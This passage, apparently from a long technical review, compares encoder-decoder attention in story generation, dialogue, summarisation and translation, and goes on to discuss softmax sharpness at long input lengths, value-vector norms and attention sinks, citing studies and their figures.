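| Aligned | 0.85 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Fixed | 0.85 bits | 0.85 bits | 0 bits |
| Flat | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 0 bits |

Fan and colleagues describe attention close to the fixed map, though probably with several salient words instead of one. If two of the four words each had a weight of 0.45 in every row and the other two each had 0.05, the row entropy would be 1.47 bits and the mutual information would still be zero. In the real model, the mutual information was presumably a little above zero, since the rows were similar but not identical.

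Mutual information doesn't depend on which source word gets the weight, so an attention map that is off by one position, like Koehn and Knowles's for German-English, can score as high as a correct one. Averaging several heads or layers before computing mutual information gives a value no higher than the average of their separate values, and often much lower.

A long story can still have a high value. With 28 prompt words, the maximum is 4.8 bits, and a story could approach it if different passages drew on different prompt words. Fan and colleagues' observation suggests that the passages in their stories did not, at least in the model's attention.

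### How much the prompt matters to a story model

Fan and colleagues also introduced prompt ranking, an automatic test of the link between prompt and story. The experimenter takes a human-written story and computes its probability under ten prompts, the true one and nine random ones. The model succeeds if the story is most probable under the true prompt. Accuracy is the success rate over 1,000 stories, and guessing would give 10%. The test uses only the model's probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an attention map.

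See, Pappu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?*, used it to compare the fused model with the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI that had already learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 has no encoder. See and colleagues gave it the prompt and the story as one continuous text and trained it further on WritingPrompts. It ranked the true prompt first for 80.2% of the stories, and the fused model for 39.8%. Three other results help to interpret the gap:

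| Model | Prompt-ranking accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Fused model, original figure | 16.3% | Fan and colleagues |
| Fused model, repeated test | 39.8% | See and colleagues |
| GPT-2, without training on WritingPrompts | 49.8% | Mao and colleagues |
| GPT-2, trained further on WritingPrompts | 80.2% | See and colleagues |
| Encoder-decoder Transformer, trained only on WritingPrompts | 80.6% | Ziegler and colleagues |

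The two figures for the fused model are far apart. See and colleagues shared their code with Fan and colleagues, who thought changes between versions of their own code might explain the difference. By either figure, the model did much worse than GPT-2. Mao, Majumder and colleagues (2019) found in *Improving Neural Story Generation by Targeted Common Sense Grounding* that GPT-2 beat it even without training on the forum's stories.

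See and colleagues speculated that GPT-2's self-attention is more powerful than the fused model's attention to the prompt, which has no separate keys and values. The last row of the table fits this idea. Ziegler, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoder-Agnostic Adaptation for Conditional Language Generation*, trained an ordinary encoder-decoder Transformer on WritingPrompts from scratch, and it scored as well as GPT-2. (Their text and table differ by a point or two on how it compares with their own method, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) A strong link to the prompt therefore requires neither pretraining nor a decoder-only design. Encoder-decoder attention doesn't guarantee one, though. When Ziegler and colleagues started the decoder from GPT-2's weights and added new attention layers for the prompt, training failed and accuracy was 9.3%, about chance.

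These results affect how much we can conclude from the 2018 observation, because Fan and colleagues were describing a model that depended rather weakly on its prompt by the standards of the following year. The Transformer that scored 80.6% also had encoder-decoder attention, but Ziegler and colleagues did not report its attention maps. If the rows of those maps were as alike as the fused model's, that would be good evidence that story writing itself produces the pattern. If they varied from step to step, the pattern would look more like a weakness of one architecture.

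A stronger link to the prompt doesn't always mean a better story. See and colleagues had both models generate each word by sampling from the k most probable candidates. When k was small, GPT-2 copied far more words from the prompt than human writers do.

### Steering attention in short stories

Some researchers have tried to improve stories by changing where attention goes. Gupta, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *WriterForcing*, used ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events. Their recurrent model reads the first four sentences and writes the fifth. The unmodified model tended to write endings that would fit almost any story. Gupta and colleagues extracted keyphrases from the first four sentences and tried several ways of directing attention to them or spreading it over more words. The versions below also used a training loss that favours rare words.

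| Change to attention | Distinct three-word sequences | Ending preferred to a rival model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 54.1% |
| Add the same keyphrase weights to every row | 0.539 | 52.9% |
| Train the total attention to match the keyphrases | 0.588 | 55.9% |
| Penalise attention to words already attended to | 0.590 | 54.7% |

The middle column is the number of different three-word sequences in the endings divided by the total number of three-word sequences, so a higher value means more varied endings. The last column comes from an automatic classifier that was right only 72% of the time, so differences of one or two points mean little.

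The method in the second row of the table pushes attention towards the fixed map because it adds the same extra weights at every step. The method in the last row pushes attention towards the aligned map because its penalty grows when a step returns to the same words. Penalising repeated attention gave more varied endings than adding fixed weights. But training the total attention did just as well, and that method constrains only the sum of the map's rows. A map with identical rows on the keyphrases could satisfy that constraint, as could a map that covers them one by one. These results therefore don't clearly show that attending to different words at different steps makes an ending better.

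In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) looked more directly at whether attention changes over the course of a story. They gave a large version of GPT-2 five sentences from ROCStories and had it write five more, always choosing the most probable next token. In 35.4% of cases, a sentence was an exact copy of the one before it. For each new sentence, Dong and colleagues computed the average attention to each prompt sentence over all heads and layers. These averages changed much less between consecutive sentences when the second was a copy of the first.

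Static attention may cause repetition, but it is at least as plausible that repetition causes static attention, because a decoder that is writing the same words again will produce similar queries and therefore similar weights. Dong and colleagues intervened while the model was writing by raising the attention scores of sentences that had been receiving little attention. Exact copies fell to 17.5%, and the share of generated tokens that also occur in the prompt rose from 50.5% to 55.8%. This shows that attention weights affect repetition, but not that each step should concentrate on a different part of the prompt, because the intervention evens out the weights between sentences.

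Dong and colleagues also suggest that the model treats distant sentences as topics, with attention concentrated on their key words, which would resemble what Fan and colleagues saw. Dong and colleagues base this on the lower attention entropy of distant sentences. However, they sum −α log α over a sentence's tokens without first rescaling the weights to sum to 1. Distant sentences receive less attention overall, and small weights give small values in this formula, so at least part of the difference comes from the calculation.

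GPT-2 divides its attention between the prompt and the story so far, so the prompt's share can shrink as the story grows. *LaPA²* (2025) measured this for text prefixes that control sentiment or topic, and found that the total attention on these prefixes falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. Encoder-decoder attention can't fade in this way because its weights on the prompt sum to 1 at every step, even if the prompt no longer affects the story.

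### Dialogue

A reply in a conversation is also open-ended, though less so than a story. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) damaged the conversation history in ten ways and measured how much the perplexity of the correct reply increased. They didn't examine attention weights. The results below are for a small encoder-decoder Transformer on three of their four datasets. DailyDialog and Persona Chat contain casual conversation. In MutualFriends, two people exchange facts to find out which friend they have in common.

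| History given to the model | DailyDialog | Persona Chat | MutualFriends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (perplexity) | 28.7 | 40.8 | 10.6 |
| Words shuffled within each utterance | +0.15 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| All nouns removed | +2.60 | +0.32 | +1.50 |
| Last utterance removed | +2.43 | +1.59 | +0.81 |
| Everything removed except the last utterance | +3.28 | +1.90 | +20.11 |

Shuffling the words in the history made almost no difference to the Transformer on any of the datasets. Sankar and colleagues infer that the Transformer may represent the history as something like an unordered bag of words. Recurrent models were more sensitive to word order. On DailyDialog, shuffling raised the perplexity of a recurrent model with attention by 2.82.

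The final row shows that the same architecture can depend heavily on particular parts of its input in one kind of conversation and barely at all in another. When the model was given only the last utterance, its perplexity rose little in casual conversation but almost tripled in MutualFriends, where the reply depends on facts mentioned earlier. On that task, perplexity rose even more for a recurrent model with attention (32.1 points) but by only 1.4 points for one without, so attention seems to be how these models used the earlier facts.

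None of this shows what the attention maps looked like. Fixed weights on content words would explain why order hardly matters, but so would attention that selects a different word at each step by its meaning, regardless of position.

### Summaries

A summary often mixes copied and new phrases, so summarisation allows a direct comparison between steps that resemble translation and steps that resemble story writing. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty*, studied versions of two pretrained encoder-decoder Transformers, BART and PEGASUS, trained on two sets of news articles. The summaries in CNN/Daily Mail are a few sentences long and take much of their wording from the article, while those in XSum are single sentences that paraphrase more freely.

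Xu and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty at each step as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, and compared word pairs that occur in the article with new ones. On CNN/Daily Mail, the median entropy was 0.95 for existing pairs and 2.27 for new pairs. On XSum, where copying is rarer, the medians were closer, at 1.20 and 1.75.

Encoder-decoder attention followed a similar pattern. Its entropy was lowest when the model was nearly certain of the next token, and rose with the model's uncertainty up to a prediction entropy of about 1.5, where it levelled off in three of the four models. At the most certain steps, the weight was largely on a few article tokens, including the word the decoder had just read and the word it was about to write. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the first word to find its place in the article and then copies the second. Attention does much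 the same in translation, where different layers align with the word just read and with the next word. When the model writes something new, its attention spreads out, so attention can be concentrated at one step and diffuse at another within a single summary. Xu and colleagues caution that concentrated attention is probably not what makes the model certain.

However, their method would miss the pattern that Fan and colleagues described. Before computing the entropy, the method discards the 5% of article tokens that received a lot of attention at the most steps. This was meant to remove full stops and other tokens with little content, but it would also remove any salient word that received a lot of attention throughout the summary.

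*Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (2019) describes decoder heads that seem to focus on key words, places, organisations or people. But the study summed each head's attention over the whole summary, so a head that attended to a name for only a few steps could resemble one that attended to it throughout. The pattern was also much less obvious for many articles, and the paper acknowledges that it may partly reflect a human wish to find interpretable heads.

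A comparison of CNN/Daily Mail and XSum comes closest to isolating the effect of the task. In *Sparsity and Sentence Structure in Encoder-Decoder Attention of Summarization Systems*, Manakul and Gales (2021) took BART models trained on each dataset and let the decoder attend only to the r sentences with the most attention at each step. Summaries were about as good as with full attention once r reached 5 on CNN/Daily Mail and about 10 on XSum, although XSum articles are shorter. That is about a sixth of the average CNN/Daily Mail article and more than half of the average XSum article. Their sample attention maps also show attention spread over more sentences for XSum.

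In CNN/Daily Mail articles, which averaged 29 sentences, the top 5 sentences held only about half of the attention, and the top 25 held 90%. But dropping everything outside the top 5 lowered the ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with a human summary, only from 44.0 to 43.9, while keeping 5 random sentences instead gave 39.1. When attention is spread out, much of the weight can evidently be of little use to the model.

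Both BART models have the same architecture and pretraining, so the difference between them must come from the further training and the articles. But both tasks are summarisation, and the comparison measures how widely attention spreads at each step, not whether the rows are alike. No published study seems to have measured encoder-decoder attention in one model across translation, summarisation and story writing, so the contrast that Fan and colleagues drew in 2018 still depends on comparing different models, trained on different data and inspected by different people.

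## Why does the task change the attention map?

The most likely reason is that few words of a story have a counterpart in the prompt, so shifting attention from one prompt word to another does little to improve the model's predictions. In translation, most output words have a corresponding source word, so shifting attention helps at nearly every step. For stories this is a conjecture, because nobody seems to have varied one cause at a time in a story model and recorded the attention maps. Parts of the explanation follow from the attention formulas, and researchers have measured other parts in translation models and small artificial tasks. Story prompts are about as long as the sentences in translation data, so input length can't be the reason, though it does flatten attention in long contexts.

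### Correspondence

WritingPrompts stories have about 26 words for each prompt word, so even if every prompt word had one counterpart in the story, 96% of an average story's words would have no counterpart in the prompt.

In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of removing the correspondence between source and target sentences while keeping everything else the same. They trained a recurrent model with attention on 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs after randomly re-pairing some of the sentences, and trained the same kind of model on film dialogue.

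| Training data | BLEU | Output length relative to human text | Entropy of output vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, intact | 27.2 | 98.9% | 9.98 |
| Translation, 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 96.6% | 9.66 |
| Translation, 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 92.6% | 9.39 |
| Translation, 100% shuffled | 0.02 | 74.0% | 4.46 |
| Film dialogue | 1.84 | 81.3% | 7.92 |

The last column is lower when a model keeps using the same few words. With more shuffling, the translations became shorter and more generic, much like the dialogue model's replies. The data alone can therefore weaken the link between input and output. However, Wei and colleagues didn't examine attention maps, and their shuffled data differ from stories. After shuffling, some pairs match exactly and the others not at all, whereas a story usually has a loose connection to its prompt. The model could still translate fairly well when only a quarter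 of its pairs were genuine, but a loose connection may be harder to learn from than an exact one in a quarter of the data.

Correspondence between input and output words also affects how attention develops during training. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) describe two stages in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. At first, the weights are nearly equal, and the model learns which input and output words tend to occur in the same sentence pairs, much as IBM Model 1 does in its first pass. Once the vector for "maison" makes "house" more probable, giving "maison" more weight lowers the loss, so training increases that weight.

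To check the first stage, they kept the attention weights equal throughout training. They then ranked the source positions by the probability that each one's vector, used alone, gave to the correct output word. On three translation datasets, the position with the most attention in a normally trained model was in the top 5% of this ranking for 29 to 36% of output words, compared with 6 or 7% by chance. So a model can learn a good deal about word translation while its attention is still uniform.

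Snell and colleagues trained a model to copy inputs that each contained the same 40 words in a new order. Each output word had an exact counterpart in the input, but co-occurrence did not help identify it, because every word occurred equally often with every other word. Some of the 20 training runs failed. When the researchers drew the 40 words from a vocabulary of 60, every run succeeded. Exact correspondence is therefore not always enough for training to succeed, and the training data must also make the correspondence easy to detect.

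Snell and colleagues didn't test stories, where co-occurrence between prompt words and story words is probably weak and mostly reflects topic. "Warrior" in a prompt makes "sword" and "armour" more likely somewhere in the next several hundred words. In text classification, where the only output is a label, they argue that a model first learns which words go with which label and then attends to those words. Similarly, a prompt word that makes many story words more likely could attract attention at every step, which might also explain why attention would settle on salient words.

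### What training rewards

The attention formulas show when training has a reason to move the weights. Let Lₜ be the loss at step t, and let rₜ be its gradient with respect to the context vector cₜ, that is, how the loss responds to small changes in cₜ. Differentiating through the softmax gives, for the score of position j,

∂Lₜ/∂eₜⱼ = αₜⱼ (hⱼ − cₜ) · rₜ

Training adjusts the scores to lower the loss, so it raises the score of position j only if adding more of hⱼ to the mix would make the correct word more probable. The change is small if hⱼ is close to the mix the decoder already receives, or if rₜ is small, which happens when the target prefix already makes the correct word nearly certain.

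This fits the suspicion of Fan and colleagues that nearby story words had crowded out the prompt. They didn't measure this, but their perplexities allow a rough estimate. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the loss fell by

ln(51.18 / 37.94) = 0.30 nats per word

between a language model without the prompt and a single model with it, both with self-attention. (A nat is the unit of loss and entropy with natural logarithms.) Without self-attention, the corresponding perplexities were 54.79 and 45.54, a difference of 0.18 nats. For comparison, guessing at random from the story vocabulary of 104,960 words would cost 11.6 nats per word, and word frequencies and the earlier text brought this down to 3.9 nats without any help from the prompt. The models with and without the prompt also differed in architecture and size, so not all of the gain need come from the prompt.

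Having the prompt improves prediction by 0.30 nats per word, or about 220 nats over an average story, which is ample reason for a model to use it. But moving attention contributes only the part of that gain that the model couldn't get from a single well-chosen row of weights used throughout the story.

### What a fixed row can do

Suppose the attention weights are the same at every step, so that αₜⱼ = aⱼ. The encoder's vectors don't change while the decoder writes, so the context vector is constant too:

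cₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ = c

The probability of the next token is then p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, c), so the decoder is a language model with one additional input, a vector c that represents the topic. In a model with several layers, each head in each layer produces its own such vector, and all of them stay constant for the whole story.

In such a model, the vector c can still represent the genre, the setting and the characters, and the decoder can use it differently at each step because the prefix keeps changing. If c contains information about both a mage and a warrior, the decoder can write about the mage in one paragraph and the warrior in the next. The model could even translate, since the first neural translators also encoded the whole source sentence in a single vector.

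The model cannot distinguish two prompts with the same c, so it assigns each possible story the same probability under both. If the encoder's vectors represented only individual words and the weights were equal, the model could not tell "the knight betrays the king" from "the king betrays the knight." The vector c also has the same number of components for any length of input, so the model is likely to lose details of long inputs. This is a serious problem in translation, where nearly every detail of the source belongs in the output, but less so in story generation, where the output can omit most of the prompt's wording.

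Rows that are only similar, like those of Fan and colleagues, have nearly the same effect. If a share δ of the weight moves to other positions between steps s and t, then

‖cₜ − cₛ‖ ≤ δD

where D is the largest distance between any two of the encoder's vectors. This holds because the change in the context vector is δ times the difference between two averages, one over the vectors that gained weight and one over those that lost it. If a tenth of the weight moves, the context vector moves by at most a tenth of D.

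The bound also shows how context mixing could contribute. An encoder that blends the whole prompt into every vector makes the vectors more alike, which reduces D, so it matters less where the attention goes. A single encoder vector might then represent the whole prompt. Snell and colleagues saw information move this way in a toy task, where a recurrent network had to detect one keyword among 40 words with its attention weights frozen at equal values. The most informative vector was at the keyword's position early in training, but at the end of the sequence after long training.

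Translation encoders mix context too, so mixing alone can't explain why attention differs between the tasks. It would only make a fixed attention row do less harm when a better row would help little with the task. Training a story model with frozen rows and measuring how much its perplexity rises would test this directly, but none of these studies did so.

### Input length

Softmax limits how concentrated attention can be over a long input. Suppose there are n positions and no two scores differ by more than Δ. The largest possible weight occurs when one position has the top score and all the others are exactly Δ lower. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the lower score gives

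largest weight ≤ e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

For one position to get half the weight, Δ must be at least ln(n − 1).

| Input length n | Largest possible weight if Δ = 5 | Δ needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.85 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 11.5 |

The first row is the length of an average story prompt, and at that length a modest spread of scores can produce sharp attention. The German sentences on which Ghader and Monz trained their translation models were almost as long, at 24.7 words on average. Length also doesn't explain the pattern Fan and colleagues saw, because longer inputs spread the weight within each row of the attention map, whereas they saw it concentrated on a few words.

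The limit does matter in contexts of thousands of tokens. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary, the scores stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. Every weight of a head that attends to the whole input must therefore approach zero as the input grows. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread of scores averaged 5.7 in the smaller of two Google Gemma models and 5.8 in the larger, so Δ = 5 is realistic for a typical head. But the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7. With a spread of 14.8, the largest possible weight is still 0.96 at 100,000 tokens, so some heads could remain sharp at lengths used in practice.

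The experiment used a network with one attention head, trained to find the largest of up to 16 items. The network was right 98.6% of the time on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384. Sharpening the attention weights whenever they were too spread out raised accuracy on 16,384 items only to 14.0%.

The table suggests that the spread of scores has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the length, n. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a 2025 method called Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies the scores by log n and a learned factor, and a 2025 proof that attention needs such scaling to stay sharp. Other analyses had found different rates, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reconciled them by showing that the right rate depends on how many competing positions have scores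 close to the maximum.

Sharpening attention can't correct wrong scores. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a test with hand-set weights on a task based on the card game SET. The sharpness that worked best for 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, while a sharpness that increased with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs worked at every size up to 364 cards. But in another test, with sets of 4,096 items, giving all the weight to the top-scoring item was right for only 36.3% of the sets because the scores contained small errors.

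*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a language model trained to find the document that answers a query. As the collection grew from 500 to 10,000 documents, the correct document's share of the attention output in one layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a vector of similar size, almost all of it from the wrong documents. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. Training the model with log-length scaling raised it to about 17%.

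Concentrated attention doesn't guarantee success. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares small language models trained on contexts of 8,000 tokens. With ordinary attention, mean row entropy rose from 4.44 nats at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, or from about half to nearly two thirds of the maximum for each length. Log-length scaling halved the increase and raised accuracy on one retrieval task at 32,000 tokens from 4% to 97%. Another model attended only to a fixed number of text blocks, and its entropy changed by just 0.31 nats over the same range, but its accuracy on an easier retrieval task fell from 89% at 8,000 tokens to 25% at 32,000 because it increasingly selected the wrong blocks.

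### Predictable words in translation

If a helpful prefix makes alignment unnecessary, then even within translation, words that a model predicts mainly from the prefix should align worse than words it predicts mainly from the source. Li and colleagues found this pattern. To sort the target words, they extended prediction difference, their masking method, to earlier target words. About 70% of the words depended mainly on the source. The table gives alignment error rates for their two methods and for fast_align.

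| Language pair and method | Words predicted from the source | Words predicted from the prefix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-English, prediction difference | 33.0% | 63.3% | 30.3 |
| Chinese-English, trained alignment model | 34.4% | 49.7% | 15.3 |
| Chinese-English, fast_align | 31.0% | 50.8% | 19.8 |
| German-English, prediction difference | 33.9% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| German-English, trained alignment model | 36.0% | 47.3% | 11.3 |
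| German-English, fast_align | 22.6% | 38.5% | 15.9 |

The gap is in the expected direction, but the prefix can't explain all of it, because the aligner fast_align doesn't use a translation model's prefix and still shows half to two thirds of the gap. Many of these words are probably hard to align because they are function words without a clear counterpart. The gap for prediction difference also comes partly from the method itself, which uses the same masking scores to sort the words and to align them. The smaller gap for the trained alignment model suggests that the translation model's vectors contain more information about these words' counterparts than prediction difference can detect.

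Li and colleagues also found that the alignment error rate generally fell as the model became more certain of a word, so predictability itself does not make a word align badly. Alignment seems to depend on whether the source or the prefix makes the word predictable.

Unlike these error rates, Ghader and Monz's results come from attention weights. Their model predicted particles and pronouns relatively well, even though its attention was more spread out for them than for nouns. They suggest that the attention either failed to focus on the right place or usefully covered several places. Another possibility is that the prefix had already determined the word, so the distribution of attention mattered little.

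## How can a heavily attended word contribute almost nothing?

A word's contribution to an attention head's output is its attention weight multiplied by a vector. A network can learn to make that vector so short that even a weight of 0.80 adds almost nothing. Transformers often learn short vectors for tokens with little meaning, such as the end-of-sentence token in translation or the first token in a language model. These tokens receive the weight when a head has nothing useful to retrieve, and they account for many of the alignment errors in translation attention maps.

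### Weight times vector

The output of one attention head at step t is

yₜ = Σⱼ αₜⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (x Wⱽ + bⱽ) Wᴼ

Here xⱼ is the encoder's vector for position j. Wⱽ and bⱽ turn it into a value vector, and Wᴼ is this head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a position's contribution by the norm, or length, of what it adds:

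‖αₜⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αₜⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

An invented row shows how far this can differ from the weight.

| Source position | Weight | Norm of f(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-sentence token | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| First word | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Second word | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The first word has less than a fifth of the end token's weight but contributes more than seven times as much.

A norm ignores direction. If two words each contributed a vector of norm 0.60 in opposite directions, the vectors would cancel out and the head would add nothing, although both words would score highly. A short vector can also matter more than a long one if later layers are sensitive to its direction. For a layer with several heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up a position's vectors from all the heads before taking the norm, which accounts for cancellation between heads but not between positions.

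Kobayashi and colleagues first applied the measure to BERT, a Transformer encoder trained to fill in missing words. BERT's inputs contain a separator token after each passage. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that many heads put large weights on the separator, and that changing those weights hardly affected the predictions. They suggested that attending to the separator was a "no-op", a way of doing nothing. In 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its vector, so the vector tended to be short where the weight was large. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones but not smaller weights, so a map of the weights would not show that BERT discounts common words.

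In a German-English translation model, using norms instead of weights lowered the alignment error rate (AER) of the best layer from 47.7 to 41.4 percent when each row was paired with the next word, and from 29.8 to 25.0 percent when it was paired with the word just read. For the word just read, the best layer was the second, which also had the largest contributions on average, so one could have found it without human links. For the next word, the layer with the largest contributions had an AER of 83.0 percent. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't explain this contrast, but the explanation may be simple. The size of a layer's contributions doesn't depend on how rows are paired with words, so this is the same second layer, and it aligns the word just read.

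Fan and colleagues examined only the attention weights in their story model. The salient prompt words probably contributed something, but nobody has measured how much.

### The end of the source sentence

Ferrando and Costa-jussà examined what goes wrong in the attention maps of translation models in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*. They trained a German-English Transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. They then scored it on the usual 508 sentence pairs with word links marked by people.

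They sorted the best layer's alignment errors into five kinds. In three of them, the largest weight was on the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. The errors involved words with a normal counterpart elsewhere, words without a direct translation, and the last pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. These three kinds made up 60.6 percent of all the errors when each row was paired with the next word, and 38.7 percent when it was paired with the word just read. The other two kinds were function words linked to the following content word, and links to other wrong words.

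The end-of-sentence token had a value vector of almost zero length in every head. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained the model five times from different random starting points, one of the five networks had a short vector for the final punctuation mark instead. Every network had such a token, but which token it was seems somewhat arbitrary.

When most of the attention weight is on an empty token, the residual connection carries the decoder's own vector through almost unchanged, so the next word depends mainly on the target prefix.

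In one example, Ferrando and Costa-jussà examine a sentence in which a speaker addresses "ladies and gentlemen" and thanks a Mr Burtone for his report. They measured how much each word depended on the source by adding slight noise to the source embeddings and recording how much the probability of the correct word varied. They then did the same with the prefix, the part of the translation already written. "Gentlemen" depended heavily on the prefix, especially on "ladies". At that step, the attention weight was largely on the end tokens and the attention output was a short vector. Of the three tokens in "Burtone", the first depended almost entirely on the source, while the later ones also depended on the pieces already written.

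Ferrando and Costa-jussà then counted how often a target token had more than half of its attention on the end tokens.

| Target word | Share with most attention on end tokens |
|---|---|
| Prepositions and postpositions | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
| Adverbs | 17.3% |
| Pronouns | 14.0% |
| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners | 9.4% |
| Numerals | 6.8% |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5% |

They read this as evidence that words which depend on their context draw attention to the end tokens. Prepositions, particles and numerals fit this well. Nouns fit less well, because they do so at more than twice the rate of determiners. This may be partly because long nouns are split into pieces, and the last piece is often predictable from the first.

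If the end tokens only absorb spare weight, the other weights in the row may still point to the right word. To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà masked the end tokens and linked each target word to the source position with the largest remaining weight. They also tried counting heads more heavily if they had more influence on the prediction.

| Alignment taken from | AER, next word | AER, word just read |
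|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Weights, influential heads count more | 47.6% | 27.1% |
| Weights, end tokens masked | 39.3% | 23.5% |
| Weights, both changes | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| Norms (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4% | 25.0% |

Masking lowered the error rate by 8.4 points for the next word and 6.3 points for the word just read. It did slightly better than norms, perhaps because an end token can still rank first by norm. With both changes, the alignments of the word just read came within about a point of GIZA++.

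The paper's full title adds that the weights "largely explain model predictions". They can do this even when they are wrong as alignments. The link from "gentlemen" to the end of the German sentence is a wrong alignment because the end token doesn't translate anything, but the weight still helps explain the prediction, since it suggests that "gentlemen" came from the prefix.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. It consists of a worked example, the near-zero vectors and the counts by part of speech. Ferrando and Costa-jussà did not test whether the model's predictions change when it can't attend to the end tokens. A large weight on an end token also doesn't show which earlier word determined the prediction, so they needed gradients to find it. "Largely explain" therefore seems too strong, although the weights do help show when a head takes little from the source.

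### Attention sinks in language models

The same pattern is common in language models without an encoder. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named it the attention sink. They wanted to run a model on endless text with limited memory, so they tried keeping the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This is how Llama-2-13B did on a book of 65,000 tokens:

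| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model needed tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered which ones. A sink that contributes almost nothing can still be important because it keeps the other contributions small. Softmax shares out a fixed total, so deleting the sink makes all the other weights larger. In the invented row above, deleting the end token would multiply the other weights by 1/(1 − 0.80) = 5 and raise the first word's contribution from 0.60 to 3.00. Setting a position's vector to zero is a different test from deleting it, because zeroing leaves the other weights unchanged.

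Xiao and colleagues suggest that the first tokens become sinks because all later tokens can attend to them. In encoder-decoder attention, the decoder can attend to every source position at every step, so a translation model can just as well use the end of the sentence as a sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that the first token of Llama 3 8B has much shorter value vectors than other tokens. Its keys are also short, but its scores are high because the keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this definition, 99 percent of the heads had a sink on natural text, and 91 percent had one on random tokens. They also trained models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid function in place of softmax,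 so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1, and no sinks emerged. This is good evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 is at least part of the cause.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. If every head in every layer mixed the tokens thoroughly, their vectors would become too similar. In Google's Gemma 7B, replacing one word ("greatest" with "best", for example) changed the other tokens' vectors much more when the start token was missing. If they are right, larger models should have stronger sinks. The share of Llama 3.1 heads that put at least 0.8 of their attention on the start token rose from 46 percent in the smallest model (8 billion parameters) to 78 percent in the largest (405 billion).

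For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest. The head therefore makes a large change when the previous token is an apostrophe and almost none otherwise.

Some sinks contribute more than this. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports figures for a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. In the layer where the start token's lead in attention was largest, it received 0.780 of the attention and had a value norm of 0.73. The language tokens together received 0.112 and had a median norm of 6.19. Multiplying attention by norm gives roughly 0.57 for the start token and 0.69 for the language tokens, so the start token contributed slightly less despite receiving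 seven times as much attention. In a decoder, however, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. Its contribution is therefore always in the same direction, much like a fixed bias.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large share of attention but contributes little. The salient prompt words in Fan and colleagues' story model would therefore count as sinks only if they contributed little.

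### Removing the sink

If heads use sinks to add nothing, they should stop doing so once they have another way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave them one by multiplying the attention output by a gate:

Y′ = Y ∘ σ(X W)

Y is the attention output, X is the attending token's vector, and W contains learned parameters. As in Fan and colleagues' fused model, the gate scales each component by a number between 0 and 1, so it can turn a head off at one token and leave it on at the next. Qiu and colleagues compared several gates in language models with 15 billion parameters.

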